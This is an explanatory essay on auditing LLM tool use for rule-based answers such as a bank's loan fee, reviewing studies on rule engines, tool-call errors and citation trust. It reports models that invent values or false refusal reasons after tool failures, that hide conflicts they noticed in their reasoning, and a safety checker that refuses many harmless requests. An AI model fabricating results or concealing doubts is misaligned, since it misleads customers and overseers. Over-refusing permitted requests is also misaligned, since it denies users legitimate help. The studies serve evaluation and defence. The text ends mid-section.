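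On FinanceBench-style questions about company filings, a system that only retrieved passages and answered from them got 52.4% right. The full system got 94.7%. Akinfaderin and Subramanian attribute 4.3 points of the gain to accounting rules that they added to the prompt. A service that Amazon sells produced those rules. The other 38 points came from the calculator, the web search and the model's freedom to work in several steps, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

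The investment audit by Barbieri and colleagues isolates arithmetic better. In their scenarios, a broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order or part of it. An investor with $900 pays $2.50 for a single order but $5.00 for two orders of $450. An order also has to be at least $250, so that the fee takes no more than 1% of it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each recommended orders in 24 such scenarios, three times for each version of the prompt. A recommendation counted as valid if it broke none of the rules:

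| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario alone | 60% valid | 53% valid |
| With the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| With the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

Telling the models the rules hardly helped, so not knowing the rules can't have been the main problem. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgment. That fits GPT-5.5, whose invalid recommendations all split orders badly or made them too small. It fits Opus 4.8 less well, because that model gave no amounts in 30 of 72 runs with the plain prompt.

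Neither model called a tool in this experiment, because the researchers put the finished arithmetic into the prompt. The results show how much a model can gain when other software does the arithmetic, but not whether the model would have sent that software the right calculations. Vargas works at Portfel Financial Wealth, but the two models come from outside companies.

### When the model writes the program

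The three calculator lines are a short program, and a model can write much longer ones, or a database query, for the system to run. Gao and colleagues made this approach well known in 2022 with program-aided language models (PAL), in which the model writes Python code and a Python interpreter produces the answer. In 2023, Faithful Chain-of-Thought applied the idea to explanation. The model translates a question into symbolic steps, and a separate solver computes the answer from them. The steps accurately show how the solver reached the answer, but not how the model came to write them.

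Code also shows a reviewer what would happen in other cases. Suppose the model writes this for the bank's fee:

fee = 0.01 × (repayment − 0.10 × balance)

The formula gives the correct result, 360, for a repayment of 60,000. For a repayment of 20,000 it gives 0.01 × (20,000 − 24,000) = −40, which means the bank would owe the customer 40. Someone who reads the formula can spot the missing lower limit of zero before any customer repays 20,000, which she couldn't do if the model had written only "360". But when the model writes a new program for every question, usually nobody reads the program before the answer goes out.

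A model can also write reasoning that looks like a program but that no software runs. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as Python-like steps, each with a function name, inputs and an output. For the loan, one step might read "subtract(60000, 24000) returns 36000". The model writes the 36000 itself, as it would in an ordinary chain of thought.

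Leng and colleagues used Python to check the written arithmetic on medical formulas and found errors in 49% of the traces. The errors made almost no difference to the final answers, which were correct in 84% of traces with wrong arithmetic and 83% of those with right arithmetic. Their grading allowed small deviations, so some of the errors may have been rounding. Even so, an auditor who reran the written steps would often get a different number from the one in the trace.

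The format is still useful for finding omissions. On questions that required the model to apply a list of medical rules, it reached the right answer 47% of the time when it evaluated every rule it had listed, and 21% of the time when the number of evaluations differed from the number of rules listed. A bank could have software flag such mismatches. But the log counts as a tool record only if it comes from the system that ran the tool, not from the model's own text.

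### When the model picks out facts for an engine

The bank could instead code the fee rule itself and have the model find only the balance and repayment in the customer's message. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that prices group travel for a state-owned tourism enterprise with more than 1,000 active price policies. Nearly all orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages.

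A model first turns each policy document into a tree of conditions, such as season and group size. Every path through the tree leads to exactly one price. Software checks the tree for missing fields, implausible prices and contradictory rules, and staff can correct it before release.

When an order arrives, a model extracts the travel dates, the group size and the services. Ordinary software finds the packages that cover those services and discards policies that don't apply to the date or type of customer. The model then picks the branch of the rules whose conditions fit the order and points to the words that support its choice. Finally, the software multiplies the price by the quantity, so the model never calculates a price.

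Zhang and colleagues tested their own system on 3,842 screenshot orders from the second half of 2025. Staff had to change the list of services in 47.9% of them, which the researchers attribute mainly to coordinators leaving services out or changing plans after submitting an order. They excluded these orders from the accuracy test, along with orders in which staff had corrected the package or policy and orders whose dates or group sizes didn't match the logged outcome. That left 1,349 orders, or 35%, with 2,598 priced items. The system made no "fatal numeric errors" on these items and got the unit price right for 85.2%.

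The first result, zero fatal numeric errors, mostly just confirms that the program works as designed, because software that can only copy prices from the tree can't invent one. A fatal numeric error means an invalid unit, a wrong total or a price that no policy supports, so a price from the wrong branch doesn't count. The customer would care more about the 384 items whose unit price didn't match the logged one. Zhang and colleagues trace these mainly to misread screenshots and to discounts that depend on evidence missing from the order, such as a military ID. Staff can correct a wrong branch with one click if they notice it.

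The enterprise reduced its order team from between 15 and 20 people to three. The remaining staff can see the facts, the chosen path and the sum for every order. In the loan case, the same arrangement would let an auditor see that the model had treated the customer's loan as a fixed-rate one, which the calculator's log alone would not show.

### When the rules run without a model

If the facts are already in a database, a model can draft the rules once and take no part in the decisions. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in venture capital to predict which founders will succeed. Earlier systems had an LLM answer every question about every founder. For 30 questions and 4,500 founders, the LLM would have to give 135,000 answers, some of which might change between runs. Mahesh and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2 write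 its questions as short Python rules. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. Ordinary code then applies the rules to every founder, and a simple statistical model weighs the results.

Software decides which rules to keep, and no person has to approve them. It keeps a rule if the rule matches between 1% and 50% of founders and those founders succeed more often than the 9% average, with a p-value below 0.05. This filter is fairly loose, because even if all 60 candidate rules from the two rounds were worthless, about three would pass the significance test by chance.

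In the final version, 37.5% of the founders the system picked had succeeded, compared with 30.0% of GPT-4o's picks. But on a combined score that also rewards finding more of the successful founders, the rules did slightly worse, with 25.0% compared with 25.7%. These figures imply that the rules found about 11% of the successful founders and GPT-4o about 16%. The rules' advantage is more in repeatability and cost than in accuracy. GPT-4o is also an old model to compare with, and most of the paper's authors work at Vela Research.

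A founder whom this system rejects could learn exactly which rules she met and how much each counted. But the rules are only correlations that a model proposed and a dataset happened to support. The bank is in a better position because its fee rule has a written source that people can compare with the code.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) applies compiled rules to law and insurance. Sergot and colleagues had already encoded the British Nationality Act as a logic program by hand in 1986. In the newer system, an LLM drafts the rules and cites the clause behind each one. Experts write test cases that the rules must pass before use. Software then turns the rules into formulas for an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The company Aethis develops this engine, so the paper tests its authors' own product.

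They concentrate on exceptions to exceptions. In an invented law for spacecraft crews, applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), except on orbital missions (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case (D). The engine evaluates

meets the requirement = A or (B and not C) or D

For a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, A and B are false but D is true, so she meets the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted her each time.

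In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly and GPT-5.4 answered all 68. The engine also scored 68, but its score means little because the answer key came from the encoded rules. The engine's lead over Opus on these scenarios disappeared in April, when Opus 4.7 got all 68 right. On 20 harder insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score in one of its two settings, and the other three model configurations got 18 or 19.

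The better argument for the engine is that it changes only when someone changes it. Between March and April, Opus 4.6 rose from 61 to 67 under the same name, with no new version announced. In March it had failed its seven problem scenarios in all 70 repeated attempts, so chance can hardly explain the difference. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60, which may well be chance. A bank that tests a rented model in March can't assume the results still hold in April.

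Rewriting the prompt didn't solve the problem either. When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly accepted 20 applicants it had previously rejected.

LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, provides a fairer test because other people wrote the questions. They are in ordinary prose, so a model had to extract the facts before the engine could apply the rules. On 949 questions from nine tasks, Sonnet 4.6 with the engine got 94.8% right. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8% and Opus 4.7 got 92.6%. Most of the questions came from six randomly chosen tasks, and on those alone the engine's lead over either Claude model was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but largely because of the prompt. On one task, its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 92.9% when the researchers left out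 the worked examples.

The gain was larger on questions with several conditions to combine. On the task of deciding whether evidence is hearsay, adding the engine raised accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 83.0% to 86.2% for Opus 4.7. Simpson and colleagues had chosen this task because it suits their engine, and they had seen its questions while tuning the system. The smaller gain for the stronger model suggests that the engine adds less accuracy as models improve. The engine's repeatability doesn't depend on the model in the same way, although the component that extracts the facts can still change.

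They say the engine is guaranteed to execute the encoded rules correctly, but someone else has to make sure that the system found the right legal text and that the rules express it. If the bank's engine contains the outdated 2%, it will charge every customer 2%, and the record of each calculation will show no error.

People therefore have to review the rules, which is difficult when they are written in code. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tests a tool that summarizes in readable form what a cloud access policy allows. The tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of checking a policy change. A fee rule is simpler than most access policies, but the bank's policy staff may be no better at reading code than those reviewers.

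### Checking a finished answer against the rules

A firm can also let the model write its answer freely and then check it against encoded rules. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) distinguishes giving a model the policy text in its prompt from translating the policy into an executable program. A formal check requires the executable program and a restatement of the model's answer in the program's terms.

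Suppose the bank encodes its rule as 1% of whatever exceeds the customer's remaining free allowance. A solver can then reach three different verdicts on the assistant's answer:

- A fee of 720 contradicts the rule. Even with no allowance left, the fee on 60,000 could be at most 600.
- A fee of 360 is possible, but it doesn't follow from the balance and the repayment alone. If the customer had already used 10,000 of her allowance this year, the fee would be 1% of 46,000, or 460.
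- A fee of 360 does follow once the system adds that she has used none of it.

The second verdict is especially useful, because it exposes an assumption that neither the citation nor the calculator's log would reveal.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use an LLM to translate a written policy into formulas for a solver, with a plain-language version of each formula. Akinfaderin and Subramanian used this service for VERAFI's accounting rules, but they put the rules into the model's prompt, where the model could ignore them, and did not run them against its answers. No solver verified the answers behind VERAFI's 94.7%.

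In *PL-Guard* (2026), a model estimates how likely certain facts are to hold in a request and its response, and a logic program applies a hand-written policy to those estimates. On a safety benchmark, this check reduced unsafe responses from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when an LLM acted as judge. But it also increased refusals of harmless requests, 14.4% compared with 5.2%. The policy did not contain business rules, and another LLM scored the results. A bank that checked its answers about fees this way could also withhold many correct ones.

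Some systems also prove that the checker matches a formal specification. In *interwhen* (2026), an LLM translates a policy into a specification, then writes the checker and the proof. Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, verifies the proof. The proof doesn't establish that the specification matches the English policy. If the LLM wrote "10% of the original loan" where the policy says "10% of the balance", the proof could still succeed.

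A check can also come before a tool runs, which matters most when the tool changes something. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests each proposed tool call against a reviewed policy, trusted data and the record of earlier steps. Its guarantees depend on the policy being encoded correctly and the data being right. If the bank's assistant could waive fees as well as calculate them, such a check could block a waiver that no employee had approved, whereas a check on the finished answer would come after the waiver had gone through.

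## What does a tool call leave unexplained?

Suppose the bank's fee rule now runs in an engine with three inputs: the balance, the repayment, and how much of this year's free allowance the customer has already used. If the model leaves out the third input, the engine assumes it is zero. A customer who owes 240,000 made an early repayment of 9,000 in March and asks what it would cost to repay another 60,000. The model sends the 240,000 and the 60,000 but not the 9,000.

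| | What the engine calculates | What it should calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowance left | 24,000 − 0 = 24,000 | 24,000 − 9,000 = 15,000 |
| Excess | 60,000 − 24,000 = 36,000 | 60,000 − 15,000 = 45,000 |
| Fee | 1% of 36,000 = 360 | 1% of 45,000 = 450 |

The fee of 360 is 90 too low, even though the tool record is complete, the arithmetic is right and the cited policy paragraph is in force. An auditor who reruns the call will get 360 again, and can find the mistake only by looking at the customer's payments, because the 9,000 does not appear anywhere in the call.

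An error can enter at six points around a tool call:

| Point | Possible error with the loan | What the tool record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model works out the fee itself | No entry |
| Which tool | The model calls the engine for another type of loan | A correct calculation under the wrong rule |
| Which inputs | The model omits the 9,000 | A correct calculation from incomplete facts |
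| How the rule became code | A developer misread the policy | The same error for every customer |
| Whether the tool works | The engine returns an old result marked as successful | A wrong result that looks normal |
| What the answer repeats | The model writes 540 when the engine returned 450 | The right fee, which the customer never sees |

### Whether to call, and which tool

If the model works out the fee itself, an auditor has nothing to rerun. The fee may well be right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, including logarithms and powers. Without a tool, the models solved 85.3% on average, and the loan sum is easier than most of those problems. But a bank that has told its auditors that an engine calculates every fee needs to know when the model calculated one instead.

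Models seem to be better at choosing a tool than at judging whether they need one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier tests, reports that leading models do comparatively well at picking a function for a single request, but much worse at deciding whether to call one at all or keeping track of a task over several turns. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), watt-tool-70B got 97.5% of calls right with a single Python tool and 96.0% when it first had to choose among several. A bank's tools may be harder to tell apart than the ones in that test, for example if it has one engine for fixed-rate loans and another for variable-rate loans.

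The surrounding software can easily catch a missing call by blocking any answer that contains a fee no tool returned. This check would not catch a call to the wrong engine. To prevent that error, the software, rather than the model, can choose the engine based on the loan type in the customer's account.

### Inputs that have the right form and the wrong value

Most of the models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* consistently made calls with inputs of the wrong type and inputs with the wrong value. The software's check on the form of a call catches only the wrong types. Developers can also prevent wrong types with *constrained decoding*, which lets the model write only text that fits the required format. But *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out that this guarantees only that software can read the call, not that the model picked the right value.

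Tasks with several steps add another difficulty, because one call needs the result of an earlier one. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), the most common failure in such tasks was using a value that no earlier step had established. The loan error is similar, since the model should first look up how much of the allowance the customer has used and then pass that figure to the engine. Making the third input compulsory would help only a little, because the model could enter zero. It would be safer for the engine to get the figure directly from the payments database, or to accept it only if an earlier database call returned it.

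Some services also accept unsupported values and report success. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when it used the service's own terms. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned zero. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no limit on company size. Every response carried the standard success code.

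Li and colleagues then sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors through Monid, a company with which they are affiliated. When the machine-readable description of an input stated which values it accepts, all 111 bad values produced an error. When only a sentence for human readers stated the accepted values, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently. But Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. So the experiment shows that software can enforce a machine-readable rule, but it provides little evidence about whether vendors who write better descriptions also run better services.

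One tool input accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only one example. All 88 attempts by twelve models to use it failed. After the researchers listed the accepted names in the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed. In 94 runs where a search returned nothing, the models' answers stated that no matches exist 41% of the time and gave an invented figure 12% of the time. The models retried with another value in only 11 of these runs, and none of those retries succeeded.

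A list of accepted values has to be complete, though. Another service described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got plausible results for the wrong cars. If the bank's engine lists only "fixed" and "variable", a model will probably label a loan as one or the other even if it is fixed for five years and variable afterwards. The list should include an option such as "other", which sends the question to an employee.

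### Queries that run but answer another question

Suppose the model does try to look up how much of the allowance the customer has used. It writes a database query for payments of the type "early repayment", but the database stores them as "EARLY_REPAY". The query finds nothing, so the model passes a zero to the engine, which again returns 360. The auditor now has complete records of both tool calls, but the fee is still wrong.

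Researchers who study how models turn questions into SQL, the usual database query language, often see this kind of mistake. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes queries that return only zeros or nothing because the model filtered for "clip" when the data contained "Clip". In an example from *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), a model looked for a city called "Fres" when it needed the county of Fresno.

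*TAHOE* (2026) separates *syntax errors*, which make the database reject a query, from *semantic errors*, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Its example of the latter is a query that returns only the top result when the user also wanted any ties. Models can fix most syntax errors because the database returns a message describing the problem. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), excluding queries that timed out, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected all but one of the errors the database reported. This process did not correct semantic errors, because they produced no error messages.

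Filters are a good place for a reviewer to start. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorted 288 semantic errors by cause and found that 129, or 45%, came from a wrong filter. Wrong links between tables came next, with 44. These counts cover only errors in the audited answers, so they don't show how often queries go wrong overall. The reference queries, which are supposed to be correct, were defective for an estimated 17.5% of the study's 508 questions, so people, including test designers, make these mistakes too.

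A query can return the right result once and still be wrong. *SpotIt* (2025) uses a program that searches for databases on which two queries give different results. In one example, the reference query and the model's query were both meant to count the male patients with a certain disease who had not stayed in hospital. Both returned 2 on the test database, but the table can list a patient more than once, and the two queries handle duplicates differently. The bank's query for used allowance might likewise work for every customer with one early repayment and fail for those with two.

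For facts that the assistant needs often, the bank's staff can write and test the query in advance and let the model supply only the customer number. For other questions, the software can show the filters in plain words. If a query returns nothing, the software should also treat the answer as unknown until a second query without the doubtful filter shows whether the customer has any payments.

### How the rule became code

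The policy allows the customer to repay "10% of the balance" free of charge. The engine uses today's balance of 240,000, which makes the fee 450. But the policy might mean the balance on 1 January, which was 249,000 if we ignore her regular payments, because she has since repaid 9,000 early. She could then repay 24,900 free this year. After the 9,000 she has already repaid, 15,900 of that is left, so the fee would be 1% of 44,100, or 441. Whoever wrote the engine had to choose one reading, and the record of each calculation shows the result of that choice but not the reasons for it.

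Trained people also disagree about such choices. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes an earlier study in which legally trained people turned parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

Bae's own study codes the Korean legal rule that decides which companies count as small or medium-sized, and compares the program's results with 10,901 statements of status from the annual reports of 1,677 listed companies. The law changed in 2015, but a transitional provision outside its main text let companies keep their old status until March 2018. Without this provision, the program agreed with 83% to 86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017. After Bae added it, agreement rose to between 89% and 90%. A bank's program could be wrong for the same reason if the bank coded its current policy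 but missed a letter that lets older loans keep an earlier fee.

Another sentence in the transitional provision has two plausible readings, which gave different results in 189 cases. The companies' statements fit Bae's reading in 130 of them. Companies can be wrong about their own legal status, so this doesn't settle what the law means, but Bae could not have got this evidence from test cases based on the same reading. If the developer who coded the bank's rule took "balance" to mean today's balance and also writes the tests, every test will confirm that choice. The bank can get a more independent check by running the engine on last year's repayments and comparing the results with the fees staff calculated by hand.

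Models that write the code add errors of their own. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated a few short legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and the researchers noticed only while preparing the paper. One contained a check that always returned true. These examples are too few to give an error rate, but they show why tests need cases in which the rule should not apply. For the bank, one such case is a repayment small enough to incur no fee.

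Another check is to have a model translate the code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may see which data. With the better of two models, the check caught 94.6% of 650 planted errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct rules. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The check also can't show which reading of an ambiguous sentence is right, because "10% of the balance" would match code for either reading. Simpson and colleagues, who built the engine for law and insurance rules, describe writing the rules as the bottleneck and don't claim to have solved it.

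### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can fail even with the right inputs and the right rule. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model tells the user when that happens. Its 1,024 questions covered 16 kinds of fictional internal system, including banking, staff records and stock control. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The researchers made the model call the tool and then returned an unusable result.

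The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's output could not support, or if it gave a false reason for refusing, such as an invented bank policy. Their main results cover 688 of the questions and exclude the other 336, which a model could truthfully refuse because they fell outside the tool's stated purpose.

The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a typical deployment prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value from the tool, 14.10% of its answers were dishonest. Without that instruction the figure was 10.17%. The way the tool reported the failure mattered much more:

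| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers under the deployment prompt |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout, marked "error" | 0% |
| A value cut off before the end, marked "ok" | 3.5% |
| Outdated or expired data, marked "ok" | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value, marked "ok" | 23.3% |
| A redacted value, marked "ok" | 45.3% |

The 45.3% includes answers that repeated the redacted text as if it were the value. These are less harmful than invented balances, because a customer who reads that her balance is "[REDACTED]" will notice the problem. The published rates don't separate the two. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the deployment prompt again increased fabrication in all three. None of the four models was among the strongest when the study appeared.

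Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding an instruction to the prompt. It requires the model to write a line with the status "OK" or "FAILED" before it answers, and to choose "FAILED" if the tool gave no usable value. With two other instructions, which told the model to verify the tool's return but gave it no named way to report failure, the rates were 4.51% and 6.54%. But every return in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A bank that adopts the instruction should test how often it makes the assistant reject good results.

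Marking failures properly is the easier improvement, because the bank can do it in the software that runs its tools, without changing the model. It won't remove the problem entirely. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused faults in tasks that used real files, databases and a web server. Four models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs. They gave a wrong answer as fact in 5.5% to 25.9% of the runs, depending on the model. When a tool openly refused access to a file, the rate was still 15.3%, compared with zero for open failures in the other study. The tasks here were longer and let models look for another way to get the answer. Any wrong value also counted as a fabrication, so ordinary mistakes probably account for some of the difference.

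The worst fault was a tool returning only part of the data, which led to a false answer 38.3% of the time. In one run, a model added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. The assistant could likewise miss the March payment if the bank's database returned only some of this year's payments.

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch such answers with software that checks whether the stated values appear in the tool returns and recalculates totals. This reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.4% across all faults. It didn't help when data was missing, because the wrong total was the correct sum of the rows that had arrived. Instructing the model never to invent values didn't help with missing data either. The model needs some sign that rows are missing, so a tool that returns payments should also return how many there are, and the software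 can compare that number with the number of rows received.

### When the tool answers a different request

A tool call can also return a complete, well-formed result that is wrong because the tool ignored part of the request. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. Eleven databases accepted at least one such request without returning an error, and the worst count was 691 times too large. These results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

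Nobody can detect such a failure from the number alone, but a few extra requests can reveal it. For any two conditions A and B, the counts have to satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a branch received 12 early repayments this year, 5 of them on fixed-rate loans. The counts of repayments that meet the condition "fixed-rate" and those that don't should be 5 and 7, which add up to 12. If the database ignores the condition, it returns 12 both times. Those counts add up to 24 instead of 12, so the software can detect the fault without being given the right count.

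Dip and colleagues built this check into the software that runs the tools and then compared ways of acting on it. Seven open models answered questions while the database silently misbehaved:

| What happens after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The software warns the model | 70.1% |
| The software warns the model, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
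| The software withholds the number | 1.7% |

The warning alone hardly helped, although the models often mentioned it in their answers. It worked better on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3% with a warning and to zero when the software withheld the number. The other two GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers about half the time or more after a warning. Because the models differ so much, it is safer for a bank to let the software decide when to withhold a number.

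The drawback of this protection is that withholding a wrong number doesn't supply the right one. While the fault lasted, the share of correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that leave the equation true. On new faults that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### Should a model believe its calculator?

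Yang and colleagues tested how far 14 models rely on their tools by altering what three tools returned. In the arithmetic test, they multiplied or divided the calculator's result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign half the time. A result of 360 might come back as 396 or −396. In the web search test, they replaced the right answer with one that was once true or easy to confuse with it, such as a former German chancellor. On average, the models repeated the altered result in 35.5% of arithmetic answers and 68.0% of search answers.

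On arithmetic problems that the models could solve without a tool, they still gave the altered result 33.5% of the time. Across all problems, the rate for individual models ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models only on search. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the altered answer about half the time.

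Sometimes a model's reasoning contained the correct value but its final answer did not. Two Qwen models provided their full reasoning text. In runs where they repeated an altered calculation, their reasoning noted a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time and included the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. Across all the models, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an altered calculation or search result warned the user. A customer who got an answer without a warning would see a fee that matches the tool record and no sign of any conflict noted in the reasoning.

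It would be a mistake to conclude that models should defer less to calculators. Designers give a model a calculator because its own arithmetic is less reliable. Suppose the calculator is wrong once in 10,000 times, the model's own arithmetic is wrong 15% of the time, and the two fail independently. Then the chances are:

- calculator wrong, model right: 0.0001 × 0.85 = 0.0085%
- calculator right, model wrong: 0.9999 × 0.15 ≈ 15%

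When only one of the calculator and the model's own arithmetic is right, it is the calculator almost 1,800 times as often. An assistant would therefore be much worse if its model followed its own arithmetic whenever the two disagreed. The experiment reversed these odds by design, so the 35.5% figure measures how models behave with a broken calculator, and few banks will have one. A good model should still question a negative fee, and the models were less likely to repeat a result when its sign was reversed.

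If the assistant repeats whatever the calculator returns, its answer is no evidence that the calculator is right. The bank has to test the calculator separately, for instance by running it on a set of loans with known fees every night and after every change. It can also have software reject any fee outside the possible range, which for a repayment of 60,000 is zero to 600.

Asking the model to verify helps a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, the models repeated 30.4% of altered calculations, down from 40.2%, and still used correct results just as well. But checking with the same engine would not reveal an error in its code, because the engine would return the same wrong fee.

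### From the return to the answer

Finally, the model has to put the result into words. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found that models sometimes compute the right value and then answer with a different one. The models had to write the input for PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry, then run the simulation and answer one of 158 multiple-choice questions about the result.

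Because the program is deterministic, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check, for each numeric answer, whether the model had computed the right value, whether that value had reached the model, and whether the model had answered with it. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish these cases.

Many systems save long tool returns to a file instead of putting them into the context, and the model selects which parts to open. When Zhang and colleagues did this, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open the simulator's report in 42% to 60% of runs. The models usually read a second file instead, which they had the simulator write and which contained the same value with more digits. In one case, the report gave the acidity as 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits and answered 2.750, one of the wrong options.

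When the report was delivered as a file instead of in the context, some of the models computed the right value about as often but answered with it less often. In a direct comparison that continued from the same finished simulations, file delivery reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. The size of that loss depends on the questions, whose wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. In other runs, the models' own file contained a different quantity, and they answered with that. A bank would care more about this second mistake, for example if the assistant reported the excess of 45,000 as the amount of the fee.

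Telling the models to round correctly did not help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source did. With the second instruction, the GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely skipped the report even without that instruction. A bank should therefore log which file or field the model read before it answered, as well as what the tool returned.

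When the answer is a fee, the bank can avoid the copying step by having software insert the engine's figure into a fixed sentence. The sentence can also state the inputs: "Repaying 60,000 now would cost you 360, assuming that you have made no other early repayments this year." The customer who repaid 9,000 in March could then notice the mistake.

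## Do readers check, and do citations help them judge?

A customer can notice a wrong assumption only if she reads the sentence that states it, and she can catch a misread policy only if she opens the link. The bank wants its citations to encourage what Microsoft (2024) calls *appropriate reliance*, which means that users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Citations that increased trust in every answer, right or wrong, might improve the bank's satisfaction scores, but they would not protect customers from a wrong fee.

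### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations as bracketed numbers, and could hover over a number to see a web address. The software searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so the cited pages did not influence what GPT-4 wrote. For some participants, the software replaced these addresses with ones it had found for other people's questions.

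Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be chance. These averages combine relevant and random citations. A regression that separates them gives:

- effect of having citations: +0.394
- further effect if they are random: −0.268
- random citations compared with none: 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

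Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is thin. They report no test of whether the estimated increase of 0.126 differs from zero, and the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The regression also treats a participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is. The effect of relevant citations is better supported, but it is less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

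Participants rarely looked at where the citations led. They hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, and counting this as checking is generous, since hovering shows a page's address but not what the page says. Of the participants shown five citations, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one, but some of these movements may have been accidental, and a mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers than a single one.

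Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they inspected. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. But participants chose when to look, so the experiment can't show whether they inspected citations because they already doubted the answer or began to doubt it after inspecting them. Participants who had inspected a random citation trusted the chatbot's next few answers about as much as before. If the bank's customers react the same way, seeing a bad citation will not make them more cautious about the answers that follow.

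Nobody recorded whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so the extra trust may have been deserved.

### Citations and wrong answers

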